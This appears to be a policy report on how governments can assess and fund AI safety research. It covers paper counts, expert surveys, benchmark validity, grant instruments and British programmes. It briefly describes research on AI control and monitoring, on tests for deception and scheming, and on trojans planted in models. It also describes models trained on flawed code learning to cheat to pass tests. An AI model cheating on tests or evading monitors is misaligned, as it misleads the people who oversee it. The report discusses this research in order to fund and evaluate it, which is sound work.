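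Conferences can miss some kinds of safety research, such as control. The conference study assigned only nine of its 2,328 safety papers to control, compared with 657 to interpretability. It may have put some control papers under related headings such as monitoring, which had 53. Still, a funder relying on this count would barely notice the field Redwood Research became known for, though donors have given or recommended over $100m for Redwood.

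Paper counts can also miss work by large organisations. OpenAlex, a widely used research database, contained no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues had to collect them from the company's website. They left out system cards, although the tests described there are a large part of the labs' safety work. Some small groups choose not to publish. By 2020, for example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had worked on AI safety for many years, kept its new research private by default.

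Counts of papers and citations rarely include failed experiments. The three conferences reject 70 to 80 per cent of submissions, and a paper showing that a promising method does not work is usually harder to publish than one introducing a new method. A group that spends a year ruling out a bad idea may save others a lot of time without publishing a paper.

### Output per pound

A comparison of productivity needs two figures for each organisation:

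output per pound = research output ÷ money spent on producing it

The numerator is already uncertain. Google DeepMind's output at the three conferences varies by a factor of 2.5, depending on whether the count includes all the papers its staff worked on or only those they led. The denominator is not public for most organisations.

| Kind of organisation | What outsiders can find | What is missing |
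|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Rough outside estimates of safety staff | Spending on safety staff and computing |
| University team | Its larger grants | Salaries and facilities that the university pays for |
| Small independent group | Many of its grants | How much of each grant it spent on research, and when |
| Government institute | Its total budget | The part spent on research that it publishes |

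The labs publish neither their spending on safety nor the number of staff who work on it. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column from March 2026, reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but declined to give their own figures. Anthropic said that the count of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number of people who work on reducing risks.

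Dividing Anthropic's 51 conference papers by these 119 people gives 0.43 papers per person, but this is an unreliable measure of productivity. The papers cover several years, while the staff estimate is for a single point in time, and Anthropic's staff did not lead all of the papers. If the company had twice as many safety staff as estimated, the figure would halve. It also leaves out computing, which can cost a lab more than the researchers who use it.

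Headcounts of outside groups have similar problems. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that an institute called CFI had 25 full-time staff. Someone who works there said that perhaps only a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks from advanced AI. Dividing the institute's relevant papers by a quarter of its staff, instead of all 25, would make it look four times as productive.

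Dividing public grant figures by paper counts can also give absurd results. The conference study found 120 safety papers that credited Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. That funder committed $519m to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and 2025 alone, which is more than $4m for each of those papers, even though the papers go back to 2019. The same calculation would make a university student with a small grant look far more productive than almost any organisation Coefficient Giving supports. It doesn't measure what a paper costs, because recipients had not yet spent much of the money, and the money also paid for training, security and research that never went to these conferences.

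Even with reliable budget figures, a funder would have to account for differences in the quality of papers. *List of AI safety papers from companies 2023–2024* describes a plan to ask safety researchers to score each paper, to compare labs on the quality as well as the quantity of their output. The compiler dropped the plan largely because he expected to struggle to find people willing to score them.

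A government could make its grantees report the staff time, computing and other funding that went into each project, including projects that failed. Over several years, this would let it compare the costs of similar projects in small and large organisations. It still could not rank the whole field, because labs that do not apply for grants would have no reason to supply the same figures.

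## How else can a funder tell whether safety research was useful?

A funder can ask experts, check whether anybody uses the results, test whether a technique fixes a measured fault, or model how much research a programme adds. None of these methods has yet shown whether small or large recipients do more useful safety research. Tests give the best evidence about a new technique if researchers compare the same AI model with and without it. To learn whether small or large recipients do better, a government would probably have to compare several hundred of its own grants, but the first round of Britain's Alignment Project had only 60.

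### Asking experts

Experts can judge research that has no users or test scores yet. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, mostly authors of important papers in those areas, and 53 replied. Each rated about five areas by giving their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

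- **Importance.** Solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10bn of damage.
- **Tractability.** About $10m of extra money over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score. The second statement is useful to a funder because it is about what the next $10m would achieve. The table shows the four areas with the highest scores, and three others.

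| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Tests of help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.2 |
| Tests for deception and scheming | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
| Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.6 |
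| Securing the supply chain | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.7 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.1 |

The exact order means little, because so few people rated each area. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the top area had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have come third, and a 3 would have put it sixth. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings.

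All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area both important and tractable. This is weak evidence that $10m would be well spent, because they were rating fields they knew and often worked in. The wording also favours research whose results are easy to measure within two years, which may be one reason tests and monitoring did well and theory did badly.

The survey compared topics, not organisations, so it gives only indirect evidence about the effect of their size. Small groups can do many of the tests near the top of the table if they have access to the models. O'Brien and colleagues think the security work near the bottom needs larger programmes lasting several years, which would suit a large organisation better.

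Judging whether a project will succeed is harder than judging whether its topic matters. In Howell's energy data, officials' rankings did not predict which firms would do well. In Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, no human idea worked for three of the seven failures. Neither study tested experienced reviewers of safety proposals, so both are weak evidence about them, but a funder has little reason to assume that its own panel predicts well.

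Reputation can also sway a panel. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that people tend to count work as safety research if it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. That helps labs and established non-profits more than newcomers. Applicants of any size can also describe capabilities work as safety research because they know the funder wants it.

### Checking who uses the results

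When a developer, testing organisation or regulator starts to use a method, someone outside the original team has judged it worth using. Redwood Research developed much of the early work on AI control, and O'Brien and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and staff at the AI Security Institute have since endorsed the approach. However, endorsing an approach takes less commitment than using it.

Inoculation prompting is an example of a technique that reached a lab's researchers partly through outsiders. It is used when training a model on flawed examples, such as computer code that cheats to pass its tests. A model trained on this code normally learns to cheat. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to cheat to every training example and removed it after training. The model then mostly wrote honest code. Their explanation is that the instruction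 already makes the model cheat, so training changes the model itself less.

The technique worked in four different settings with little loss of the skills the training was meant to teach. But the researchers have to know in advance which fault they want to prevent, and in some cases the trained model became more willing to follow harmful requests.

Only two of the paper's 11 authors were Anthropic staff. Two were on a fellowship that Anthropic runs, five were from MATS, one was from Redwood and one was from Constellation, another organisation in the field. Tan and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same title, studied the technique at the same time and named it. Outsiders therefore did much of the work. The experiments do not show that Anthropic uses the technique to train the models it sells.

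The case also shows why adoption is a poor guide to whether a grant made a difference. Two groups had the same idea at about the same time, so if a public grant had paid for one of the papers, labs could still have learned of the technique from the other.

Organisations sometimes adopt a method that does not do what they think it does. BBQ is a set of questions that tests models for social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that models' ranking by BBQ accuracy is closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests. Companies still often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias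 when they release a model.

If a funder rewards adoption, labs have a clear advantage because they can put their own methods into their next models. Counting only use by other organisations would remove most of this advantage and make adoption harder to fake. But a lab may use an outsider's method without saying so, so the funder may need to ask labs in confidence which methods they use.

### Testing whether a technique works

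Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 40 of 100 tests, but in only 10 after researchers apply a new technique. By this measure, the technique has removed three quarters of the fault. The result does not depend on who did the work, and other researchers can check it. The main difficulty is choosing a test that measures safety.

Ren and colleagues examined whether models do well on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put all the scores on a common scale and combined them into one number for each model:

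capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is the model's score on each benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight. Principal component analysis, a standard method, picks the weights that best separate the models. The resulting number captured about 71 per cent of the variation between them.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. Without ties, the formula for this is:

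ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The result is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, ρ is 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
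| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly track capability. It is hard to guess which ones from their topics, because ETHICS and the sycophancy test are both about good conduct but their correlations with capability have opposite signs.

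A benchmark that tracks capability can still measure something valuable, such as truthfulness. But if models improve on it anyway as they get larger, a grant to speed up that improvement may add little in the long run. A lab can also raise its score by training a larger model and present this as progress on safety. Small groups can't do that, so comparing applicants' scores on such a benchmark would favour labs.

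Comparing one model before and after a change avoids most of this problem, because the technique then has to explain the improvement. Ren and colleagues doubt that such a rule would survive once a benchmark becomes popular, and would rather have benchmarks that capability cannot raise. Their example is calibration, or whether a model is right as often as it expects to be. A common measure of this, the Brier score, has two parts:

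Brier score = calibration error + average of p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that the model's answer is right. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and both know it. Their calibration is equally perfect, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, and a lower score counts as better. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had one of only 0.20.

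More recently, Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently. Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than sharing a subject did. The differences in ranking may also arise because a word like "bias" covers several things. The findings held for models from before and after October 2024, so they are not limited to old models.

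*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which are unsafe. The main score ignores how many safe records the model correctly calls safe, so a program that answered "unsafe" every time would get 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

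Another test, AgentHarm, gives a model a higher safety score the less of a harmful task it completes, so a model that tries to do harm and fails looks safer than one that succeeds. Of the 18 models compared, the best score was for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that wrongly called 96 per cent of R-Judge's safe records unsafe.

Many benchmarks also don't resemble real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of the field, reports that 68 per cent of safety benchmarks test only single exchanges with a model. A technique could do well on those benchmarks and still fail when an agent works for hours.

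A funder should ask for results on the same model with and without the technique, and for a check on the model's other abilities. It should also use some tests the recipient hasn't seen, because recipients of any size can tune a method to a test they know. A small group can compete with a lab on equal terms when the model is one that anyone can download. Small groups can also check the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues, for example, are five independent researchers, and Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of chip time, which would cost roughly $4,200 at $4 an hour.

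### Modelling research years per dollar

Tests can't measure the value of a programme that trains researchers, because most of the research comes years later. One model of such programmes instead estimates how many years of research they add. Its unit is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability, at the peak of their career, on making AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them. For each participant, the model calculates:

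adjusted research years = role × ability × Σ(time × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of staying in AI)

The sum runs over the years of a career. A research scientist has a role value of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or doctoral student 0.1. Relevance compares the person's topic with the one in the unit. The discount makes research worth 20 per cent less for each year of delay, on the grounds that early researchers influence a young field more. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it, so the model combines additionality and usefulness in one figure.

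This example leaves out most of these adjustments. A programme spends $200,000 on ten students, each with a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. Without the programme, they would work on something irrelevant to safety. The programme therefore adds an expected 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 research years per million dollars.

The full model compares four student programmes with two direct grants for research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that somebody plants in an AI model and can trigger later. It relies on a guess that this topic is ten times as relevant as the one in the unit. The last two columns of the table show the results if that guess is ten times too high or too low and nothing else changes.

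| Programme | Adjusted research years per $1m | If trojans have a relevance of 1 | If trojans have a relevance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipends for undergraduate research | 340 | 340 | 340 |
| One year's funding for a scientist | 170 | 17 | 1,700 |
| Student group at a top university | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Five years' funding for a doctoral student | 35 | 3.5 | 350 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | 19 | 19 | 19 |
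| Fellowship for high-school students | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The doctoral student moves from fourth place to last or second, and the scientist from second to fourth or first. Some students on the other programmes might also work on trojans, which would change those programmes' figures too. The results also depend heavily on the guess that both grants go to people with ten times the average ability. Lowering that to the average would have the same effect as the third column.

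According to the model's write-up, its inputs are first guesses, and plausible views about relevance could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold. Anyone who favours a particular programme can therefore choose inputs that make it come out best, without making an arithmetic error. The model is still useful for showing what a funder has to believe for a programme to be the best choice.

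Some of the inputs also affect how large and small organisations compare. Valuing a professor as highly as ten scientists favours universities. A separate estimate of universities' contribution to AI safety disfavours them, because it counts their related work as 80 per cent less useful than work aimed directly at the risks of very advanced AI. In the discussion of that estimate, one researcher thought this reduction could be anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent. A university project would be worth a fifth of a similar project at a specialised safety group if the reduction were 80 per cent, and a fiftieth if it were 98 per cent.

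Cheap programmes do well in such models, but their returns may fall as they grow. The estimate for undergraduate stipends is based on a budget of $50,000. A government with $5m to spend might not find a hundred times as many suitable students.

### Learning from a funder's own grants

A government can get better evidence by planning each grant round so that it can later compare recipients with similar applicants who got nothing. To do this, it first needs to keep every applicant's score and ask all applicants to agree to a short follow-up two or three years later. Without that comparison, it can see what its grants paid for but can't tell what would have happened anyway.

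A funder that scores applications can compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, as Howell did with energy firms. This costs almost nothing, but few applicants in any round are that close to the cut-off, and the panel must not adjust scores after seeing where it falls.

A lottery among near-ties gives clearer results. Suppose a panel can fund 60 proposals. It chooses 40 outright, then draws lots for the last 20 grants among 60 proposals that it cannot tell apart. Any later difference between the 20 lottery winners and the 40 losers is due to either the grant or chance. As with applicants near a cut-off, the result applies only to borderline proposals.

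The funder also needs a fair measure of what the applicants produced. It could ask experts to rate reports with all names removed, so that a lab's reputation doesn't affect its ratings. Raters will sometimes still recognise the lab, for example when a report describes an unreleased model. The funder can ask them to guess who did the work and check whether those who guess correctly give different scores. Raters should also see projects that failed. Small and large recipients may apply for different kinds of work, so the funder should compare them within the same topic.

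### How many grants would a comparison need?

The number depends on how different the two groups really are. With the usual standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference), a rough formula is:

grants needed in each group = 16 ÷ D²

D is the true difference between the groups' average ratings, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings vary within each group.

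| True difference (D) | Grants in each group | Total | Rounds of 60 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (large) | 25 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.5 (medium) | 64 | 128 | 3 |
| 0.3 (modest) | 178 | 356 | 6 |
| 0.2 (small) | 400 | 800 | 14 |

Comparing 30 grants to small recipients with 30 to large ones in a single round can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.73 standard deviations or more. With a difference that large, the average grant in the better group would do better than about three quarters of those in the other. If the true difference were 0.3 standard deviations, a single round would detect it only about one time in five.

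These numbers assume perfect ratings. If the correlation between raters is only 0.3 (an invented figure), detecting a medium difference takes about 210 grants in each group with one rater per grant, or about 110 with three. Paying for more raters may therefore be cheaper than waiting for more rounds.

Rare successes are a bigger problem. Suppose one grant in 50 leads to a major advance, whoever receives it. In a round with 30 small and 30 large recipients, there is about a 50 per cent chance that one group has such a success and the other has none. A minister could easily mistake this for proof that one kind of recipient is better.

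Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with their benchmarks. Among the first seven models they tested, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognising safe records in R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

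A funder needs even more data to find out whether grants change more in small organisations than in large ones, because it has to compare winners with losers among both. If grants have a medium effect overall, about 128 applicants are enough to detect it. Detecting a difference of the same size between the effects on small and large organisations takes about 512 applicants, and detecting a difference half that size takes about 2,000. No single safety programme is likely to have that many near-ties, so governments would have to use the same scoring and follow-up for years and pool their results.

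One round can still give a rough idea of additionality. If the funder contacts the 40 applicants who lost the lottery and half of them have done the project anyway, the true share for borderline proposals is probably between 35 and 65 per cent. Even this wide range is better evidence than the applicants' own claims that they could not go ahead without the money. Splitting the 40 into small and large organisations would leave about 20 of each, and a gap of less than about 30 percentage points between them could easily be due to chance.

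## How do public programmes divide the money, and which instruments suit which recipients?

Britain's public programmes for AI safety research mostly fund university teams. Universities lead 29 of the 37 projects from two of these programmes, small research organisations and individual researchers lead five, and a national institute, a company and a government body lead one each. No frontier lab leads a project, but labs have helped to pay for grants to outsiders. The programmes' rules partly explain this pattern, because they suit employers with cash reserves and a finance office. A funder that wants to reach small groups, or to get something useful from a lab, needs other ways of paying them.

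### The Alignment Project

AISI opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15m from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists. That was a large sum for the field at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had put about $12m into technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before. That estimate covers a much narrower category of work than the $168m the funder committed to safety, security and training.

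The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. By then, new partners had raised total funding to £27m, an average of £450,000 per project. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1m.

At that average, the original £15m would have paid for about 33 projects, and the later £12m for the other 27. Funding the 41 shortlisted proposals that were rejected would have cost roughly another £18m. Some presumably failed on quality, but a funder with extra money should first find out how many were good enough to fund.

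The winners include large universities and specialised organisations. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research institute in Germany, is using its grant to employ five full-time researchers for two years to study whether models can detect when someone is testing them. If that award stayed within the usual £1m limit, each researcher costs at most £100,000 a year.

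Stanford leads at least three of the 60 projects. One is an attempt to make the training of AI models more predictable. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more, on the mathematics of misalignment and on learning people's honest preferences.

How much extra research such a grant produces depends on what the university charges to it. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states no preference between paying for a professor's time and paying for postdoctoral researchers. Paying existing salaries adds little research, so the institute could increase the extra research it funds by paying for a professor's time only when the university hires someone to take over the professor's other duties.

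In a field this small, a funder's advisers may also apply to it for money. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), Bengio is one of the experts who advise the Alignment Project on its research focus. Independent reviewers and a board chose the winners, the rules require AISI to consider conflicts of interest, and there is no sign that Bengio influenced the award to LawZero. If the funder published who stepped aside from each decision, outsiders could check how it handled conflicts of interest for every grant.

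### Labs as funders

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6m, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the money funds more of the projects that reviewers have already vetted and does not influence selection. It also concedes that labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research, and lists conceptual and theoretical research among the work that independent teams should do.

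The AI Security Institute's rules allow funders more influence than OpenAI's statement suggests. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI's statement is compatible with this rule, because OpenAI joined late and may never have used this right. But the rule also applies to Anthropic, which has been a member since the launch.

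Rules on publication may matter more than rules on selection. AISI decides case by case whether to restrict publication, depending partly on who provides the money. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in a funder's model might therefore not know in advance whether they can publish it. AISI could remove this doubt by giving every recipient the right to publish and listing which funder paid for each project.

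### The missing second round

In February 2026, the government announced the winners and promised a second round that summer (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the date in March on its page *Our priority research areas*. By August, its page *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI still expected to run "further academic grant programs". No new call seems to have followed. The Treasury promised £120m in October, which could be spent on grants but doesn't have to be.

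A change like this hurts small groups more than large ones. A university can keep employing a professor who had planned to apply, but a non-profit with six months of money left may have to lay people off. If AISI means "academic" literally, non-profits may also be unable to apply to whatever comes next. A funder that cannot promise a date should say so early, because groups hire based on such promises.

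### Paying after the work

The Alignment Project covers all eligible costs, but AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on its progress. Waiting for payment is a minor inconvenience for a university but can be a serious obstacle for a new non-profit. AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

A group with a £450,000 grant for 18 months would spend £25,000 a month. If each claim takes a month to process, the group will have spent £50,000 before it receives anything, and it will need a reserve of that size until the project ends. AISI also checks applicants' finances, so a group may fail the check because it has little money, which is also why it needs the grant. Paying two months in advance would solve the problem. If the group collapsed, the government would lose at most £50,000, or 11 per cent of the grant.

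Other conditions also favour established employers:

- The lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole project. AISI accepts independent researchers but may have to find them a host.
- Grants do not pay for training, because AISI expects teams to have the necessary skills already. If experienced researchers are scarce, this rules out one way of getting more of them.
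- Companies may get venture capital from the coalition's private investors, who receive shares in return, instead of a grant. A company that has had more than £315,000 of certain public support within three financial years may be ineligible for a grant.

Venture capital suits a start-up that sells a safety tool, but not one whose main result is a method that every lab should copy for free, because investors would earn nothing from it.

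### The smaller British programmes

AISI's Challenge Fund has £5m, according to DSIT, and gives grants of £50,000 to £200,000, so it can make 25 to 100 awards. Only universities and non-profits can apply. The fund is for research that would not otherwise occur, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, but it pays in arrears. These rules conflict, because a group that cannot start without the grant is also unlikely to have the cash to cover two months' costs.

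The fund does at least aim to decide quickly, within about ten weeks of an application, which matters a lot to a group that is running out of money.

An earlier programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded research on protecting the services and infrastructure that use AI, such as hospitals and telecoms networks. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports over 300 applications and 20 awards of up to £200,000, which comes to at most £4m. More than 150 outside reviewers drew up a shortlist of 82, a panel assessed those, and the Institute made the final choice. The programme used more than seven outside reviewers for every grant awarded, and such thorough reviewing is hard to justify for grants this small.

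The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs high-risk research, has a larger programme, the £59m Safeguarded AI. The programme's researchers are developing mathematical languages for describing what an AI system may do, so that a simple program can check a proof that the system stays within those limits. The table compares who leads the 20 Systemic Safety Grants with who leads 17 of the theory projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*.

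| Lead | Systemic Safety Grants | ARIA theory projects |
|---|---|---|
| University | 17 | 12 |
| National institute or government body | 2 | 0 |
| Company | 1 | 0 |
| Small research organisation | 0 | 3 |
| Individual researcher | 0 | 2 |

These figures cannot show whether small non-profits did badly in the Systemic Safety Grants or seldom applied, because they don't include the number of applicants of each kind. ARIA's list shows that a public body can pay individuals and tiny organisations directly. Of the 17 projects, four of the 12 at universities and two of the five elsewhere have closed. These proportions are close, and a closed project may have finished, so they are not evidence that small recipients are less reliable.

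ARIA had also invited bids for a single £18m award to a new organisation that would do the programme's machine-learning research. It seems to have dropped the plan, since the programme now consists of theory, a software platform, work on how society would use the tools, and applications. It makes sense to commit the largest award last, because the field changes fast and a funder can cancel an award cheaply before anybody has hired staff for it.

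### Canada, the United States and the EU

Canada and Australia have put money into the Alignment Project through their AI safety institutes. Joining an existing fund saves a small programme the cost of building its own review system, but it gives one British institute a lot of influence over which ideas get public money. Canada set up its institute in 2024 with C$50m over five years, and a charity, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs much of the institute's research programme.

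In the United States, the National Science Foundation started a $20m programme on safe machine learning with Open Philanthropy in 2023. In December 2025 it announced Tech Labs, an initiative for independent research teams outside universities, with planned awards of $10m or more a year. Tech Labs is the closest American counterpart to core funding for a research non-profit, though it is not specifically for AI safety. It would suit an established team of dozens better than a new group of five.

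The European Commission has bought safety work as well as giving research grants. In 2025, its AI Office invited bids for about €9m of technical help with assessing AI risks, divided into six contracts on topics such as cyber attacks and loss of control. Splitting the work let a specialised group bid for one topic without having staff for all six.

### Grants for small groups

Staged grants suit groups with no track record if the first grant pays for an informative test. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) planned its Systemic Safety programme this way. *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* announced about 20 exploratory grants, with an invitation to bid for larger ones later. AISI's later description of its grants covers the 20 projects but no larger second stage.

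The main drawback is the gap between stages. A team of three that costs £25,000 a month needs £100,000 to cover a four-month gap, which is as much as many first grants. The funder can avoid most of the delay by using interim results to decide on the second grant two months before the first one ends. It could also pay successful groups' salaries while it draws up the new contract.

Core funding suits a group that has a good record and changes its projects often. The British programmes described above pay for projects instead, and AISI recommends only six to 24 months for most Alignment Project grants. A group on such grants has to keep applying for new ones, and it cannot easily drop a project that turns out to be a bad idea.

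Critics of core funding point out that the funder cannot tell what its money bought, and that a weak group can survive on it for years. Limiting the grant to a share of the group's costs reduces both problems. If a group costs £1.5m a year, the government could pay £500,000 a year for four years, with a thorough review in the third. The group would still have to convince somebody else to pay the other £1m a year. Such a grant is worth most to a group that depends on a single donor.

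For very small grants, a government can pay an intermediary to choose the recipients, which is called regranting. An intermediary that received £5m and kept 10 per cent as a fee could make 45 grants of £100,000, so the fee would be about £11,000 per grant. That is good value if officials would otherwise spend £20,000 awarding each grant themselves.

Intermediaries don't always make small grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, including Apollo Research and the California Institute of Technology, that share more than $5m, an average of over $450,000 each. A government that wants an intermediary to make small grants therefore has to specify the grant size in the contract.

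A more serious worry about regranting is that an intermediary will fund its friends, or groups that private donors already like. To guard against this, the government could hire two or three intermediaries with different backgrounds, publish every award, and reserve part of the money for applicants who have never had a grant from the field's main donors. It would still have less control than if it ran the programme itself, so regranting is better for sums it can afford to waste occasionally.

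### Computing power and model access

Some funders offer small groups computing power as well as money. The Alignment Project provides cloud computing from Amazon and other suppliers, credits for using AI models, and advice from AISI's researchers. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* combines grants, computing power and office space in San Francisco and Berlin, and gives priority to people who will work there. This arrangement is convenient for a new group but doesn't help one based elsewhere.

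Credits from an AI lab are a less certain benefit than cash. The £200m in credits for Britain's biosecurity work is twice the £100m in public funding for the new laboratory reported in Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. But the £200m presumably reflects what customers would pay, and supplying the service may cost the companies much less. Credits also tie the research to the donors' own models and do not by themselves let anyone inspect a model's internals.

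Testers can also lose access for political reasons. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. Anthropic had also told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had its Mythos 5.1 model. In October 2026 the minister for AI confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the agreements with the labs are voluntary.

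A funder can protect recipients from some of this by buying computing from several suppliers and supporting work on models that anyone can download. For projects that need a closed model, the funder should get the lab's written agreement before paying salaries. If the lab then withdraws, the recipient should be free to spend the rest of the grant on something else.

### Subsidy rates and matched money

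Governments that subsidise company research often pay a smaller share of the costs for larger firms. The European Union's General Block Exemption Regulation sets the highest share that member states can pay without asking the Commission for approval.

| Kind of research | Small firm (under 50 staff) | Medium-sized firm (under 250) | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research | 100% | 100% | 100% |
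| Industrial research | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Experimental development | 45% | 35% | 25% |

Industrial research seeks knowledge for new products, while experimental development turns existing knowledge into a product. For both, a government can raise the share of costs it covers by 15 percentage points, up to a maximum of 80 per cent, if the firm shares its results widely or works with suitable partners. The caps apply to commercial activity, so a government can usually pay the full cost of independent research at a university or non-profit.

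A lower subsidy rate can increase additionality even if it leads to fewer extra projects. Suppose that a government offers to pay half the cost of 100 projects at large firms, each costing £1m, and that the firms would have carried out 80 of them anyway. The government spends £50m and gets £20m of extra research, so additionality is 0.4, assuming that the firms do no other research with the money they save. If the rate is 25 per cent instead and five of the 20 extra projects no longer go ahead, the government spends £23.75m and gets £15m of extra research, which raises additionality to 0.63.

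Staff numbers only approximate how much money an applicant has, so a funder could also ask about reserves and lower the rate for applicants that could pay for the project several times over. Groups might then spend or hide their reserves before applying, so the threshold should be high enough that prudent savings don't lower a group's rate.

The funding rate matters little to a frontier lab. A lab that wants to do a project does not need 25 per cent from the government, and one that doesn't may refuse even 50 per cent, because the project would take scarce engineers away from other work. Falling rates are therefore most useful for ordinary technology companies, since non-profits need full funding and the rate hardly affects what frontier labs do.

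Matched funding requires another funder to contribute before the government pays. It makes public money go further if that funder would not otherwise have supported safety research. But a group with wealthy contacts can find a match easily, while one that criticises the field's main donors may not find any.

The Alignment Project avoids this by collecting contributions for the whole fund, so applicants don't have to bring their own donors. It also accepts projects with other funding, as long as they declare it. Not all of the extra £12m pays for additional research, because some partners would have spent their share on other safety projects. A government could ask each partner what it would otherwise have done with the money, but would have to take the answer partly on trust.

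### Buying results from labs

A contract for a specified result avoids the main problem with general safety grants to labs. The government might buy an experiment on an unreleased model and pay most of the price only when the lab publishes the full results. An outside group could design the experiment and analyse the data, so the lab supplies the model and engineers but does not judge its own product.

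The contract can be worthwhile even if the lab was already planning the experiment, because the government would be paying for publication. The contract should therefore require the lab to publish failures too, with a delay for details that would help an attacker.

Research is also hard to specify in advance, and a tightly written contract stops the lab from following up a surprising result. Contracts therefore suit measurements and replications better than open-ended exploration, for which a funder would usually do better with a university or a small group.

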